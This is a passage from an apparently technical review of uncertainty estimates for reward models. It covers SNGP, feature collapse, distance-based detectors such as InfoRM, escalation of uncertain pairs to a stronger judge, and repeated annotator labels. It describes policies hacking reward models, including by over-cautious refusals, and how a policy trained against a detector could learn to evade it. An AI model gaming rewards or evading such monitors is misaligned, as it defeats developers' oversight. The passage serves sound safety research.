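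*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) extends the guarantee to a whole network by multiplying the limits for its blocks. This guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With 24 blocks and α = 0.1, the final distance is between 0.08 and about 10 times the original. With α = 0.5, it is between 0.00000006 and about 17,000 times the original, which guarantees almost nothing. But tight bounds push each layer towards copying its input, which limits what the network can learn, according to *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023).

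Liu and colleagues acknowledge that strictly preserving distances is impossible in practice and probably undesirable, since networks usually compress their inputs. For a preference model, Xu and colleagues normalise the linear output layer in each transformer block, but this alone does not bound the whole block. They also use only the embedding of the last token, so one vector has to represent two long responses.

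The output layer approximates a Gaussian process, a model in which nearby inputs have similar outputs. The similarity of two embeddings h and h′ is

exp(−‖h − h′‖² / 2)

This is 1 for identical embeddings, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. Computing with the similarities between all training pairs would be too slow, so SNGP converts each embedding into a long list of random cosine features, φ, whose products approximate these similarities. It then treats the features much as the Bayesian linear head treats an embedding:

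variance = φᵀ Σ φ, where Σ⁻¹ = τI + sum over training pairs of p(1 − p) φφᵀ

In this formula Σ is the covariance of the output weights, and τ is a constant like λ.

SNGP has an advantage over the linear head in the length example. The linear head extrapolates in a straight line, so its uncertainty stays fairly low even for a reply three times as far out as any in the training data. In SNGP, similarity falls with distance in every direction. A reply much longer than those in the training data would therefore get a high variance, even though the data covered the length direction, but a padded reply of ordinary length would not.

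Xu and colleagues divide the predicted reward gap by a factor u, the square root of 1 plus a multiple of the variance. With u = 2, a gap of 3 becomes 1.5, which lowers the preference probability from 0.95 to 0.82. Because u is always positive, the division never changes which response wins, so the gate has to use u itself as the signal for escalation.

Labels affect the variance only through p(1 − p) and the embeddings, which SNGP learns during training. Flipping every label need not change the variance. If training starts from the same hidden layers but with the signs of the output weights reversed, the hidden layers receive the same updates and only the sign of the output differs. Flipping only some labels does change what the hidden layers learn, but nothing in the formula makes the variance rise where the labels are wrong.

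SNGP's random features can also make its uncertainty too narrow where there is no data. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) fitted SNGP to a simple curve with a gap in the data. Its uncertainty in the gap was wide with 1,000 training points, but with a million it was as narrow as in regions full of data. This happens because SNGP has a finite number of random features, and enough data anywhere can determine all their weights. Their alternative approximation keeps the uncertainty wide in the gap. Gillis and Trappenberg still rank SNGP among the strongest single-model methods, though it misses the uncertainty about which of several different solutions training might have reached.

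### When different inputs get the same embedding

All these scores fail if a model gives an unfamiliar input the same embedding as a familiar one, a problem called feature collapse. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) attributes it to classifier training, which rewards a network for predicting labels. The network can therefore discard any information that doesn't help predict them, including information that would reveal an unfamiliar input.

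van Amersfoort and colleagues showed how severe the damage can be. They trained classifiers with Gaussian-process output layers on CIFAR-10 and tried to detect photographs of house numbers. One method had an AUROC of 0.498 with an unconstrained network, no better than chance, and 0.959 with residual connections and spectral normalisation. A second method improved from 0.876 to 0.958. The constrained and unconstrained networks also had different architectures, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference. In a separate comparison, *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) attributes most of the protection to the residual connections. Training a network to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse.

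Accuracy tests do not reveal the problem. The unconstrained networks of van Amersfoort and colleagues were still about 94% accurate. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) compares two networks that both classify a toy dataset with about 99% accuracy, although one has collapsed features. Accuracy can also improve while a distance-based score gets worse. When Ren and colleagues trained a network on genomic sequences for longer, its test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%, but the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.66 to 0.53. Collapse may not have caused this drop, since the AUROC of the relative distance rose during the same run.

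Preference training could teach a reward model to keep information about length and tone but discard whatever shows that a reply is evasive. A helpful long answer and an evasive one would then have nearly the same embedding, and no score computed from those embeddings could separate them. Complete collapse is less likely in a language model than in a small image classifier, because language models have residual connections and must retain a lot about a text to predict the next word. But losing only the features that distinguish good responses from bad ones would be enough to cause this problem.

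### The case against detection by distance

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better formulas cannot solve the problem. Detecting out-of-distribution inputs means deciding whether an input came from a different source than the training data, but a distance-based score measures whether the input produces unusual features in a model that learned its features for another purpose. The paper identifies two ways in which the results differ.

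The features may not distinguish new inputs from the training data. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested it on images of dogs. Its training had not required it to separate dogs from cats, and their embeddings overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, where chance is 0.5.

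To find out how common this is, they trained a linear classifier on labelled embeddings of familiar and unfamiliar images from larger datasets. No real detector has such labels, so they treated this classifier's error as the lowest any method could achieve with those features. For the hardest images, the error stayed above 5% even for a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data. A more flexible classifier might have separated the embeddings somewhat better, so the exact figure is uncertain.

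The other failure occurs when the features distinguish the inputs in only a few directions and irrelevant directions hide the difference. Li and colleagues gave the Mahalanobis distance an unfair advantage by using the unfamiliar images to decide how many principal directions to keep, and its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. The best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made detection of other sets worse, so a developer who doesn't know which unfamiliar inputs will appear cannot choose the directions in advance. The relative distance helped with an older type of network but brought little or no improvement for vision transformers.

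Even dividing by the variance can make detection worse. For one ImageNet model, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the estimated covariance with one that treats all directions alike. Detection of unfamiliar images steadily improved, even though the fit to the familiar images got worse. A covariance estimate can therefore fit the familiar data closely without indicating where unfamiliar data will fall.

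They also tested a Bayesian output layer like the linear head. As they added training images, its uncertainty shrank and it became worse at detecting unfamiliar images. They argue from this that a model with unlimited data would have no epistemic uncertainty, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. That conclusion doesn't hold for directions that the data never cover. In the length example, a million more pairs that differ only in length would leave the uncertainty about verse at 1. But real embeddings usually vary at least slightly in most directions, so enough data will shrink the uncertainty almost everywhere.

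Adding a category for "anything else" works only if the developer can anticipate the unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network rejected bottles and cans but did not reliably reject hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups. A gate trained on known reward hacks would probably have the same limitation.

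Distance-based detection works well in some settings. Linderman and colleagues note that the plain and relative Mahalanobis distances are the best methods on OpenOOD, a broad benchmark for out-of-distribution detection in images, when the embeddings come from vision transformers. However, no method is best on every dataset, and the results depend heavily on the model that produces the embeddings.

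### When unfamiliarity causes the error

A gate should catch judgments that are likely to be wrong, wherever the responses came from, so some failures to detect unfamiliar responses do no harm. Li and colleagues took a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another and gave it sentence pairs from a different collection, based on image captions. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pairs, standard confidence scores also accepted at least 95% of the new ones. But the new collection uses the same task and the same three possible answers, so many of the accepted answers may have been right.

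Distance can predict errors when unfamiliarity causes them. Let x be a new pair of responses, x′ the nearest training pair, and d the distance between their embeddings. If the true reward gap and the predicted one can together change by at most K for each unit of distance, then

error at x ≤ error at x′ + K · d

A short distance therefore guarantees a small error only if the reward model is accurate on the nearby training pair and quality changes gradually across the embedding space. A bias learned from the training labels violates the first condition. Feature collapse violates the second, because two pairs can then share an embedding but differ in which response is better. Even when both conditions hold, a long distance makes a large error possible but not certain, as the harmless verse shows.

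Distance should help in test judgment 3 because a multilingual language model probably separates Yoruba and English in its embeddings. In test judgment 4, the bias comes from the training data. If those data contain many long replies, the evasive reply lies close to them, so its distance is near zero even though its reward has the same bias.

Liu and colleagues give a more general argument for using distance, based on the worst case. If nothing is known about the labels outside the training distribution, and they could be as unfavourable as possible, the best strategy is to trust the model on familiar inputs and give every answer equal probability on unfamiliar ones. This requires some estimate of how familiar an input is. Liu and colleagues call the strategy conservative, because an unfamiliar input often resembles a known class, as a pickup truck resembles other trucks. Assuming the worst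 is easier to justify when a policy is optimised against a reward model, because training pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates.

Searching for high reward may or may not lead a policy away from the reward model's training data. If the policy finds unusual text that no annotator saw, the misjudged responses will tend to be far from that data, provided the embedding captures what makes them unusual. But a policy can also get undeserved reward while staying close to the data, by producing more of the long replies or lists that the reward model already overrated. In a small experiment by Sahoo and colleagues, the policy with the most reward hacking was also the closest to the reward models' training data. On ordinary benchmark pairs, however, Xu and colleagues found that their reward model became less accurate as its SNGP uncertainty rose.

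## Do distance-based scores catch bad reward judgments?

Two studies from 2025 tested distance-based scores on reward judgments. Xu and colleagues used one to choose which judgments to send to a stronger judge. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used one to flag responses that exploit a reward model. Developers had tried distance scores in assistant training by 2022, but to screen users' requests rather than check rewards.

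### Escalating the uncertain pairs

Xu and colleagues trained a preference model with 8 billion parameters on 6,766 pairs of responses. When a pair's SNGP uncertainty, u, exceeded a threshold, they sent the pair to DeepSeek-R1. For comparison, they also sent it the same number of pairs chosen at random. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Where a row has two shares, the first is for RewardBench.

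| Share of pairs escalated | RewardBench, by uncertainty | RewardBench, at random | RM-Bench hard subset, by uncertainty | RM-Bench hard subset, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | 87.3 | 44.9 | 44.9 |
| About 2% | 88.0 | 87.2 | 45.5 | 45.6 |
| 9.2%, 10.7% | 89.2 | 87.5 | 49.2 | 48.0 |
| 24.1%, 26.7% | 90.6 | 88.2 | 56.9 | 54.0 |
| 42.5%, 44.1% | 91.6 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 59.1 |
| All | 92.3 | 92.3 | 78.9 | 78.9 |

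On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 9.2% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 worked as well as sending a random 42.5%, and took 245 seconds instead of 541. Time fell proportionally less than the number of calls because DeepSeek-R1 took longer on the uncertain pairs. On the hard subset of RM-Bench, choosing pairs by uncertainty was no better than choosing them at random at the smallest budget, and only slightly better at the next smallest.

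The average accuracy of random escalation lies on a straight line between the preference model's accuracy and DeepSeek-R1's, so escalating 9.2% of RewardBench should give about 87.8%. The random draws in the experiment did slightly worse than that, which makes the uncertainty score's lead look larger. Measured against the line, its lead at 9.2% is about 1.4 points instead of 1.7.

On RewardBench's safety pairs, random escalation beat uncertainty-based escalation at the two largest budgets, with 90.2% and 91.6% against 89.8% and 90.0%. Part of this was luck, since 91.6% exceeds DeepSeek-R1's own score on all the safety pairs (91.1%). The straight line predicts 89.8% and 90.1% for random escalation, so escalating by uncertainty did about as well as chance. Escalation can only improve accuracy by the difference between the two scorers on the escalated pairs, and DeepSeek-R1 was just 1.7 points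 more accurate on safety overall.

The preference model's accuracy drops as u rises, with p-values below 10⁻²⁹ on RewardBench and 10⁻¹³⁶ on RM-Bench. The p-values are this small mainly because the benchmarks are large (2,985 and 11,943 pairs), and they correspond to rank correlations of only about 0.2. Given how often the preference model was wrong, this implies an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.7 for detecting its errors. Using u to choose which judgments to escalate would therefore beat choosing at random, but a gate based on u would still accept many wrong judgments.

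### Is it the epistemic part that helps?

Although u is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, Xu and colleagues compared it only with random escalation. It beat that baseline, but a cruder signal might have done so too.

One such signal is the topic. DeepSeek-R1 was 36 points more accurate than the preference model on RM-Bench's mathematics pairs and 34 points more accurate on code, but less than 1 point more accurate on safety. At the largest budget, escalating pairs by uncertainty raised accuracy on mathematics from 59.5% to 83.5%. Escalating a random two thirds of the mathematics pairs should do the same. A gate that only recognised mathematics and code could therefore have produced much of the lead on RM-Bench. Xu and colleagues do not report how many pairs of each topic they escalated.

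RewardBench provides better evidence that the score also works within a topic. On its chat pairs, the preference model scored 95.8% and DeepSeek-R1 95.5%, but the combination reached 98.3% at the largest budget. Sending chat pairs to DeepSeek-R1 at random should, on average, give a result between 95.5% and 95.8%. Selecting pairs by the score must therefore have sent DeepSeek-R1 some pairs on which it did better than the preference model and held back some on which it did worse.

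Another cheap signal is the reward margin, the size of the predicted gap between the two responses. A gate could escalate the pairs with the smallest margins, where the predicted probability is closest to 0.5. This needs no SNGP layer, and it would choose different pairs:

| Pair | Probability for A | u | Gate on u, threshold 1.35 | Gate on margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar but close | 0.5 | 1.1 | Keeps the score | Escalates |
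| Unfamiliar but one-sided | 0.9 | 1.4 | Escalates | Keeps the score |

If u is useful because it measures epistemic uncertainty, DeepSeek-R1 should correct more errors among pairs of the second kind. Neither the main experiments nor the appendix tests this or compares u with total uncertainty. Xu and colleagues do show that u is higher on the two benchmarks than on the preference dataset, even for pairs with similar margins, so u doesn't depend only on the margin. But this result is about where pairs came from. It doesn't show whether u predicts errors among pairs with the same margin, which is what matters for a gate.

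The benchmarks could not test the main promised benefit, which is to avoid escalating contested pairs like the one in test judgment 2. Both benchmarks label one response in every pair as correct, so they are a poor source of such pairs. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) advises developers to distinguish the two types of uncertainty in reward models, and says that models that capture epistemic uncertainty are generally more robust on out-of-distribution inputs. The routing results are consistent with this advice but provide little evidence for making the distinction.

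The margin might not have been a strong competitor. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts and asked whether small margins showed where a check against the reference labels would help. The benefit of checking depends on two things:

expected gain = chance that the choice is wrong × average loss when it is wrong

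GPT-5's choices were slightly more often right when its margin was larger, with a correlation of 0.06. But the correlation between margin and gain was only −0.03, partly because wrong choices with large margins tended to lead to slightly larger losses. This result may not carry over to reward models. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and its top score was tied on 99% of prompts, so there was hardly any margin, whereas a preference model's output is continuous.

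### Does better routing train a better policy?

Xu and colleagues then used the gate during reinforcement learning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on 19,456 prompts, with four responses to each, and tested it on three benchmarks of open-ended instructions. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure win rates against older GPT-4 models, and MT-Bench gives a score out of 10.

| Escalation during training | Arena-Hard (%) | AlpacaEval, corrected for length (%) | MT-Bench |
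|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | 25.40 | 7.65 |
| 6.6% by uncertainty | 28.9 | 26.28 | 7.65 |
| 6.4% at random | 26.5 | 25.70 | 7.71 |
| 9.0% by uncertainty | 28.9 | 26.34 | 7.63 |
| 9.3% at random | 27.7 | 25.14 | 7.41 |
| 18.3% by uncertainty | 29.8 | 26.45 | 7.71 |
| 17.5% at random | 28.5 | 25.98 | 7.45 |

Escalating by uncertainty gave higher win rates than random escalation in all six comparisons, but the differences are small. The confidence intervals on Arena-Hard extend about 2 points either way, and they cover only grading uncertainty, not variation between training runs. The policy trained with 6.4% random escalation did worse on Arena-Hard than the one trained with none, even though DeepSeek-R1 is a more accurate scorer than the preference model. This drop is probably noise of about the same size as the effects. Mixing DeepSeek-R1's verdicts, which count as a gap of −2, 0 or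 2, with the preference model's continuous gaps might also do some harm.

A threshold of 1.35 escalated about a quarter of the benchmark pairs but only 6.6% of the pairs that arose in training. By this measure, most of the policy's responses were closer to the preference data than the benchmark responses were. Training was also short, at 76 batches of 256 prompts, so the policy had little time to learn to exploit the preference model. The experiment suggests that routing may help a lightly trained policy, but it does not test routing under strong optimisation, where developers most need a gate.

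### Distance from the starting policy

Miao and colleagues look for reward hacking with their own reward model, InfoRM, which compresses each response into an embedding of 128 or 256 numbers before predicting its reward. For a pair in which annotators preferred A to B, training maximises

log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − β · [KL(A) + KL(B)]

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry objective. InfoRM represents each embedding as a distribution, and the KL terms measure how far the distributions for A and B are from a standard normal distribution. These terms penalise storing any detail of a response in its embedding, so training should keep only details that help predict the labels. A bias such as a preference for length may remain, because length helps predict the labels if annotators favoured long responses. In practice, however, policies trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter responses than policies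 trained with a standard reward model.

To detect reward hacking, Miao and colleagues' method, InfoRM, computes the Mahalanobis distance between a new response's embedding and the embeddings of responses the policy wrote before reinforcement learning. SNGP instead measures distance from the preference data, so it could miss the long, evasive reply in test judgment 4. InfoRM could still flag that reply if the policy rarely wrote such replies before reinforcement learning.

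But a policy can also exploit a reward model by doing something ordinary too often. For example, Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue policy overused lists. If a starting policy already used lists in one in twelve answers, no single list would be an outlier, and only the change in frequency would reveal the hack.

### How well does it detect hacking?

Miao and colleagues trained policies from four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and examined their responses to prompts from 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled a response as hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of caution, or strayed far from the question. In InfoRM's embeddings, the hacked responses were consistently much further from the starting policy's responses than the other responses were. Plain Euclidean distance and cosine distance did not clearly separate the hacked responses from the others.

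The evidence is a set of plots of these distances, with no AUROC or error rate, so it is hard to say how well a gate based on them would perform. The labels cover only three kinds of hacking, all fairly blatant. Ren and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance is very good at detecting inputs that differ greatly from the training data but often fails on those that differ only slightly. A fluent, relevant answer with a persuasive mistake would be a harder test, and GPT-4 would not label it as hacked under the three criteria.

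Miao and colleagues use a significance test to decide which responses to flag. If the starting policy's embeddings follow a 128-dimensional normal distribution, their squared distances average 128, and only 1% exceed about 168. The test flags any response whose squared distance is above that threshold. They use the share of flagged responses to measure how much reward hacking is occurring.

The 1% figure is optimistic for two reasons. Miao and colleagues remove the starting policy's most extreme responses before fitting the distribution, which makes responses that are unusual but not hacked look further from it. Also, even a well-calibrated test is calibrated only for the starting policy's responses. Suppose 50 of a new policy's 1,000 responses are hacked and the test catches 40 of them. If it also flags 1% of the other 950, about four fifths of the flagged responses are hacked. If harmless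 changes in style raise that 1% to 10%, the share falls to about 30%.

### Error or departure?

By construction, the distance measures departure from the starting policy. It indicates errors only if bad responses depart further than good ones.

Distance-based scores did catch bad reward judgments in these experiments. Responses that GPT-4 did not label as hacked stayed close to the starting policy's responses, even though training had improved the policies. The compressed embedding seems essential. In a standard reward model's embeddings, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacking, and Miao and colleagues conclude that the method applies only to InfoRM. A developer therefore can't simply add the test to an existing reward model.

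Beneficial departures might be larger when a policy learns something new, such as a method of proof that the starting policy never used. The effect is easiest to see when the distance becomes a penalty during training:

adjusted reward = r − γ · distance

With 128 dimensions, a typical response from the starting policy has a distance of about 11.3. With γ = 0.1, the value Miao and colleagues recommend, a response at distance 21.3 loses one more point than a typical one, whether it is a hack or a better answer. A better answer at that distance outscores the typical one only if the reward model rates it more than a point higher. A gate that escalated distant responses could recover better answers that the penalty would reject.

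The next table compares policies based on Llama 2 7B, with GPT-4 as the grader. Each cell gives the percentages of comparisons that the policy trained with the distance penalty won and lost; the rest were ties. The KL penalty, the standard alternative, restricts changes in the probabilities of individual words.

| Prompts | Against InfoRM with no penalty | Against InfoRM with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
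| Anthropic-Helpful | 28.2 won, 24.2 lost | 57.0 won, 13.0 lost |
| AlpacaFarm | 28.6 won, 27.6 lost | 40.6 won, 18.6 lost |
| Anthropic-Harmless | 39.2 won, 16.3 lost | 30.0 won, 24.2 lost |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 41.3 won, 18.1 lost | 31.5 won, 27.3 lost |

Adding the distance penalty helped most on the two safety datasets, where policies trained with InfoRM alone still showed some hacking. It made little difference on the two general datasets, so it did not visibly limit useful changes to the policy. The KL penalty apparently did, since the policy trained with it lost heavily on those datasets. This is the best evidence that distance in InfoRM's embedding is more selective than a general restriction on change. The evidence is indirect, though, because GPT-4 both graded the comparisons and labelled the hacks, so any bias it shares with the reward model would go unnoticed in both.

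Miao and colleagues also justify their penalty theoretically. If the reward is a weighted sum of the embedding's dimensions, the lowest reward that is still plausible, given the uncertainty about the weights, is the estimated reward minus a multiple of a Mahalanobis distance. They derive this distance from the preference data, then substitute the starting policy's responses by assuming that both come from the same distribution. That assumption is doubtful in their experiments, where the preference data came from Anthropic's datasets and the starting policies were other companies' models fine-tuned on shared ChatGPT conversations. The proof therefore supports a penalty on distance from the preference data more directly than the one they used, which is on distance from the starting policy's responses. They also treat the two responses in a pair as independent, although both answer the same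 prompt.

### Training against the detector

A distance penalty gives the policy an incentive to find responses that earn high rewards without looking unusual. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls this a fundamental adversarial tension in monitoring a model during reinforcement learning. With the penalty in place, very few of the policies' responses were outliers, but that is weak evidence that the penalty worked, because it rewards small distances. GPT-4's grades, a more independent check, did not decline late in training. However, each policy made only one pass through its training prompts, and a policy trained for longer might still learn to evade the detector.

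Miao and colleagues' other use of the score avoids this incentive. They trained a policy with a standard reward model and used InfoRM only to monitor its responses. The share of outliers stayed low at first, then rose sharply as the grades GPT-4 gave the responses fell. Stopping training at the rise gave a better policy than either training to the end or using a KL penalty. This required the score only to detect a change across many responses, not to identify any particular bad judgment.

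*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains an auditor against a policy that searches for ways to exploit a fixed reward model. The auditor learns to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activations, then reduces the reward for suspicious responses during the final policy's training. Unlike a distance-based score, the auditor learns from examples of exploits, so it could recognise a hack that lies close to ordinary responses. It could also miss exploits that the first policy never found.

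*RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, shows that trained detectors do face this risk. Fine-tuning a language model to recognise hacking raised its average AUROC across several sources of examples but made it markedly worse on one of them. A version trained by reinforcement learning to state a probability improved by 0.018 on that source, which it had not seen in training, and by about 0.035 on familiar ones. The benchmark could provide the kind of figures InfoRM's evaluation lacks.

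No replication of either 2025 study appears to have been published, and reward modelling has changed since. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 stopped using reward models that output a single number and instead has the policy itself judge responses against written criteria. Kimi K3 uses a judge that writes its own criteria and ranks responses in a tournament. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) moves the gate inside such a judge, which reasons at length only when its internal uncertainty is high. A judge that works from a prompt may have no set of preference pairs from which to measure distance. Developers would then have to measure distance from something else, such as responses that people have already checked.

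## Can annotator disagreement be told from a judge's ignorance?

Suppose a reward model gives a probability of 0.5 that an annotator prefers response A in each of 1,000 comparisons. Annotators might be evenly split on every pair, as in test judgment 2, in which case the 0.5 reflects their disagreement. Or they might be unanimous on every pair, for A in half of them and for B in the other half, but the model can't tell which pairs are which. The 0.5 then reflects the model's ignorance.

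With one label per pair, both worlds produce about 500 labels for A and 500 for B, with no pattern the model can detect. A second label from another annotator distinguishes them, because the two labels agree on about half the pairs in the split world and on all of them in the unanimous world. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) makes the same argument about X-rays. If a model gives a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast, one diagnosis per scan cannot show whether the scans are ambiguous, but a second doctor's opinion can.

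### What a second label measures

Let p be the share of annotators who prefer A for a given pair. Among the pairs that a model treats alike, p has an average p̄ and a variance v. A single label favours A with probability p̄, whatever the variance. Two labels for the same pair agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and averaging this over the group gives

agreement rate = p̄² + (1 − p̄)² + 2v

The agreement rate therefore gives an estimate of v. When p̄ is 0.5, an agreement rate of 50% means v is 0, 70% means 0.1, and 100% means 0.25, the maximum. With 1,000 pairs, the sampling error in v is only about 0.008.

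The same check works on a calibrated ensemble that gives A a probability of 0.95 in many comparisons. If every pair divides annotators 95 to 5, two labels for the same pair agree 90.5% of the time. If annotators unanimously prefer A in 95% of the pairs and B in the rest, two labels always agree. Repeated labels show that some predictions in the group are confidently wrong, as in test judgment 4, but they don't identify which unlabelled pairs have wrong predictions.

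The two labels for each pair have to be independent. If one annotator labelled each pair twice, the labels would usually agree even on contested pairs, and human disagreement would be mistaken for the model's ignorance. Developers often take a majority vote before training, which also removes the evidence of disagreement.

### Why a model cannot learn its ignorance from single labels

Some methods train a model to output a distribution over p instead of a single probability. A narrow distribution is supposed to mean that the model's estimate of p is reliable, and a wide one that it is not. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) calls such a model a second-order learner and shows that ordinary training gives it no incentive to represent its ignorance of p accurately.

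The simplest training method draws values of p from the belief and averages their losses. With squared error, and with y equal to 1 for a label of A and 0 for B, this average is

(y − p̄)² + variance of the belief

Suppose the belief about p is evenly divided between 0.2 and 0.8, and the label is A. The loss is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34, whereas certainty that p is 0.5 would have a loss of only 0.25. Any spread in the belief adds to the loss, so training removes it. The best output is complete certainty that p is 0.7, whether seven of ten labels are for A or 7,000 of 10,000.

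Developers can counteract this with a penalty, weighted by λ, for moving away from a uniform belief. Bengs and colleagues prove that when λ is too small, the model always reports certainty, and when it is too large, the model stays uncertain even with unlimited data. Their proofs don't rule out intermediate values, but the reported uncertainty still depends on which one the developer chooses. In a simulation with 1,000 coin tosses, raising λ from 0.1 to 10 made the belief about ten times as wide. With 100,000 tosses, the belief was almost equally wide for a fair coin and for one with a 5% chance of heads, although that many tosses determine the biased coin's probability more than twice as precisely.

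A follow-up paper, *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), extends the negative result beyond these losses. It concludes that no loss function seems to reward faithful reports of epistemic uncertainty the way standard losses reward accurate probabilities.

These results don't apply directly to ensembles, whose spread comes from differences between training runs. But an ensemble trained on single labels has no more evidence about which world it is in, so its spread depends on assumptions built into the models and their training. These assumptions can help. For example, if similar pairs have similar values of p, single labels for many neighbouring pairs can replace repeated labels for one pair. If the assumptions are wrong, the ensemble can converge on a wrong answer with high confidence.

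Bengs and colleagues trace the problem to a lack of suitable data. To learn a distribution over p, a model would need to observe different values of p for the same input, but each input has only one true value. Methods that use repeated labels avoid this by changing what they estimate. They define epistemic uncertainty as the actual variation in p among inputs that the model treats alike, and repeated labels can measure that variation.

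### Predicting pairs of labels

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a model to predict two annotators' labels for the same input, with the first label available when it predicts the second. They compare this to a student looking at someone else's answer. A model that already knows p gains nothing from the first label, because the two labels are independent once p is known. A model that does not know p can improve its second prediction, and the size of the improvement shows how much it was missing:

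epistemic variance = P(A) · [P(second label is A, given that the first is A) − P(A)]

In the split world this is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0, and in the unanimous world it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. The method needs repeated labels only for training. To score a new input, the model computes its probability for A once with no earlier label and once as if an annotator had already chosen A.

Johnson and colleagues prove that if the model's predictions for pairs of labels are calibrated, this variance equals the average squared distance between the predicted probability and the true p. They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by at least 50 people. For a harder version, they added classes and scrambled the centre of each image. The table compares each method's estimated squared error with its actual squared error, summed over the classes.

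| Method | Ordinary images, estimated | Ordinary images, actual | Harder version, estimated | Harder version, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Pair prediction | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction with SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's actual error almost tripled on the harder version, but its estimate of that error did not change. SNGP, the distance-based method that Xu and colleagues used for reward judgments, also greatly underestimated its error until it was combined with pair prediction. All the methods were trained on the same two labels per image in the final stage of training, but the ensemble and plain SNGP treated the labels as separate examples and so lost the information about whether they agreed.

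The guarantee depends on calibration, which is hard to achieve. Some pair predictors overfitted and produced negative variances, which are impossible, so Johnson and colleagues added a penalty for them. The images also came from the same distribution as the training data, and the guarantee does not extend to responses from an optimised policy.

Repeated labels can also test a reward model that developers have already trained. Let p̂ be its probability for A and let y₁ and y₂ be two annotators' labels. Johnson and colleagues correct unreliable uncertainty estimates with the product

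(y₁ − p̂)(y₂ − p̂)

The noise in the two labels is independent, so on average the product equals (p − p̂)², the squared error of the prediction. On a contested pair with p̂ = 0.5, the product is 0.25 when the annotators agree and −0.25 when they disagree, so it averages to zero. On test judgment 4, with p̂ = 0.95 and two labels for B, it is 0.90. Squaring the error against a single label would give 0.25 on every contested pair, even though the model's prediction is exactly right.

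Unlike ensemble disagreement, this product includes errors that all the models share. It is too noisy to judge a single pair, but its average over a few thousand pairs can show whether a gate's epistemic estimates match the reward model's actual errors.

### How many labels are enough?

Ahdritz and colleagues generalise the idea from two labels per input to any number, k. Their model predicts a mixture of values of p, such as "half the pairs at 0 and half at 1". They call the model higher-order calibrated if, among all inputs given the same predicted mixture, the true values of p follow that mixture. The aleatoric estimate then equals the average true disagreement across those inputs, and the epistemic estimate equals the true variation between them. The proof makes no assumption about how the data were generated.

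Nobody observes p directly, so the practical version compares the predicted mixture with the pattern of k labels per input. Two labels are enough to determine the variance of p, but not the entropies in the standard split. Consider two groups of pairs:

| Values of p in the group | Two labels agree | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 0.2, half at 0.8 | 68% | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
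| 64% at 0.5, 18% at 0, 18% at 1 | 68% | 0.64 bits | 0.36 bits |

Two or three labels per pair would follow the same distribution in both groups, so it would take a fourth to tell the groups apart. A developer with two labels per pair should therefore measure epistemic uncertainty by variance instead of mutual information.

A developer can use this method without retraining a reward model. Ahdritz and colleagues group inputs by an existing model's predictions, collect k labels for each input in a sample from each group, and use the observed label patterns as the group's mixture. For two outcomes and two labels per input, their bound requires about 1,000 label pairs per group to estimate the pattern to within 0.1 on their distance measure with 95% confidence. Ten groups would require about 20,000 labels.

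They tested this on CIFAR-10H with an ordinary image classifier. The aleatoric estimates became more accurate as k increased, and using more than two labels clearly helped. Images with mostly epistemic uncertainty tended to show familiar objects from odd angles or in close crops, but people still recognised them easily. Images with mostly aleatoric uncertainty were often blurry or ambiguous, and annotators disagreed about them.

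The split depends on how finely the model separates its inputs. A better model that learned to separate the pairs in the unanimous world would predict 0 for some and 1 for others, and the epistemic uncertainty would disappear. All pairs in a group receive the same score, so a gate cannot use that score to choose between them.

### Reward models that output a variance

Some reward models output both a mean and a variance for each response. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proposes them for preference data with hidden context, meaning anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the model's input, such as who the annotator is. The value of a response to a randomly chosen annotator follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, so

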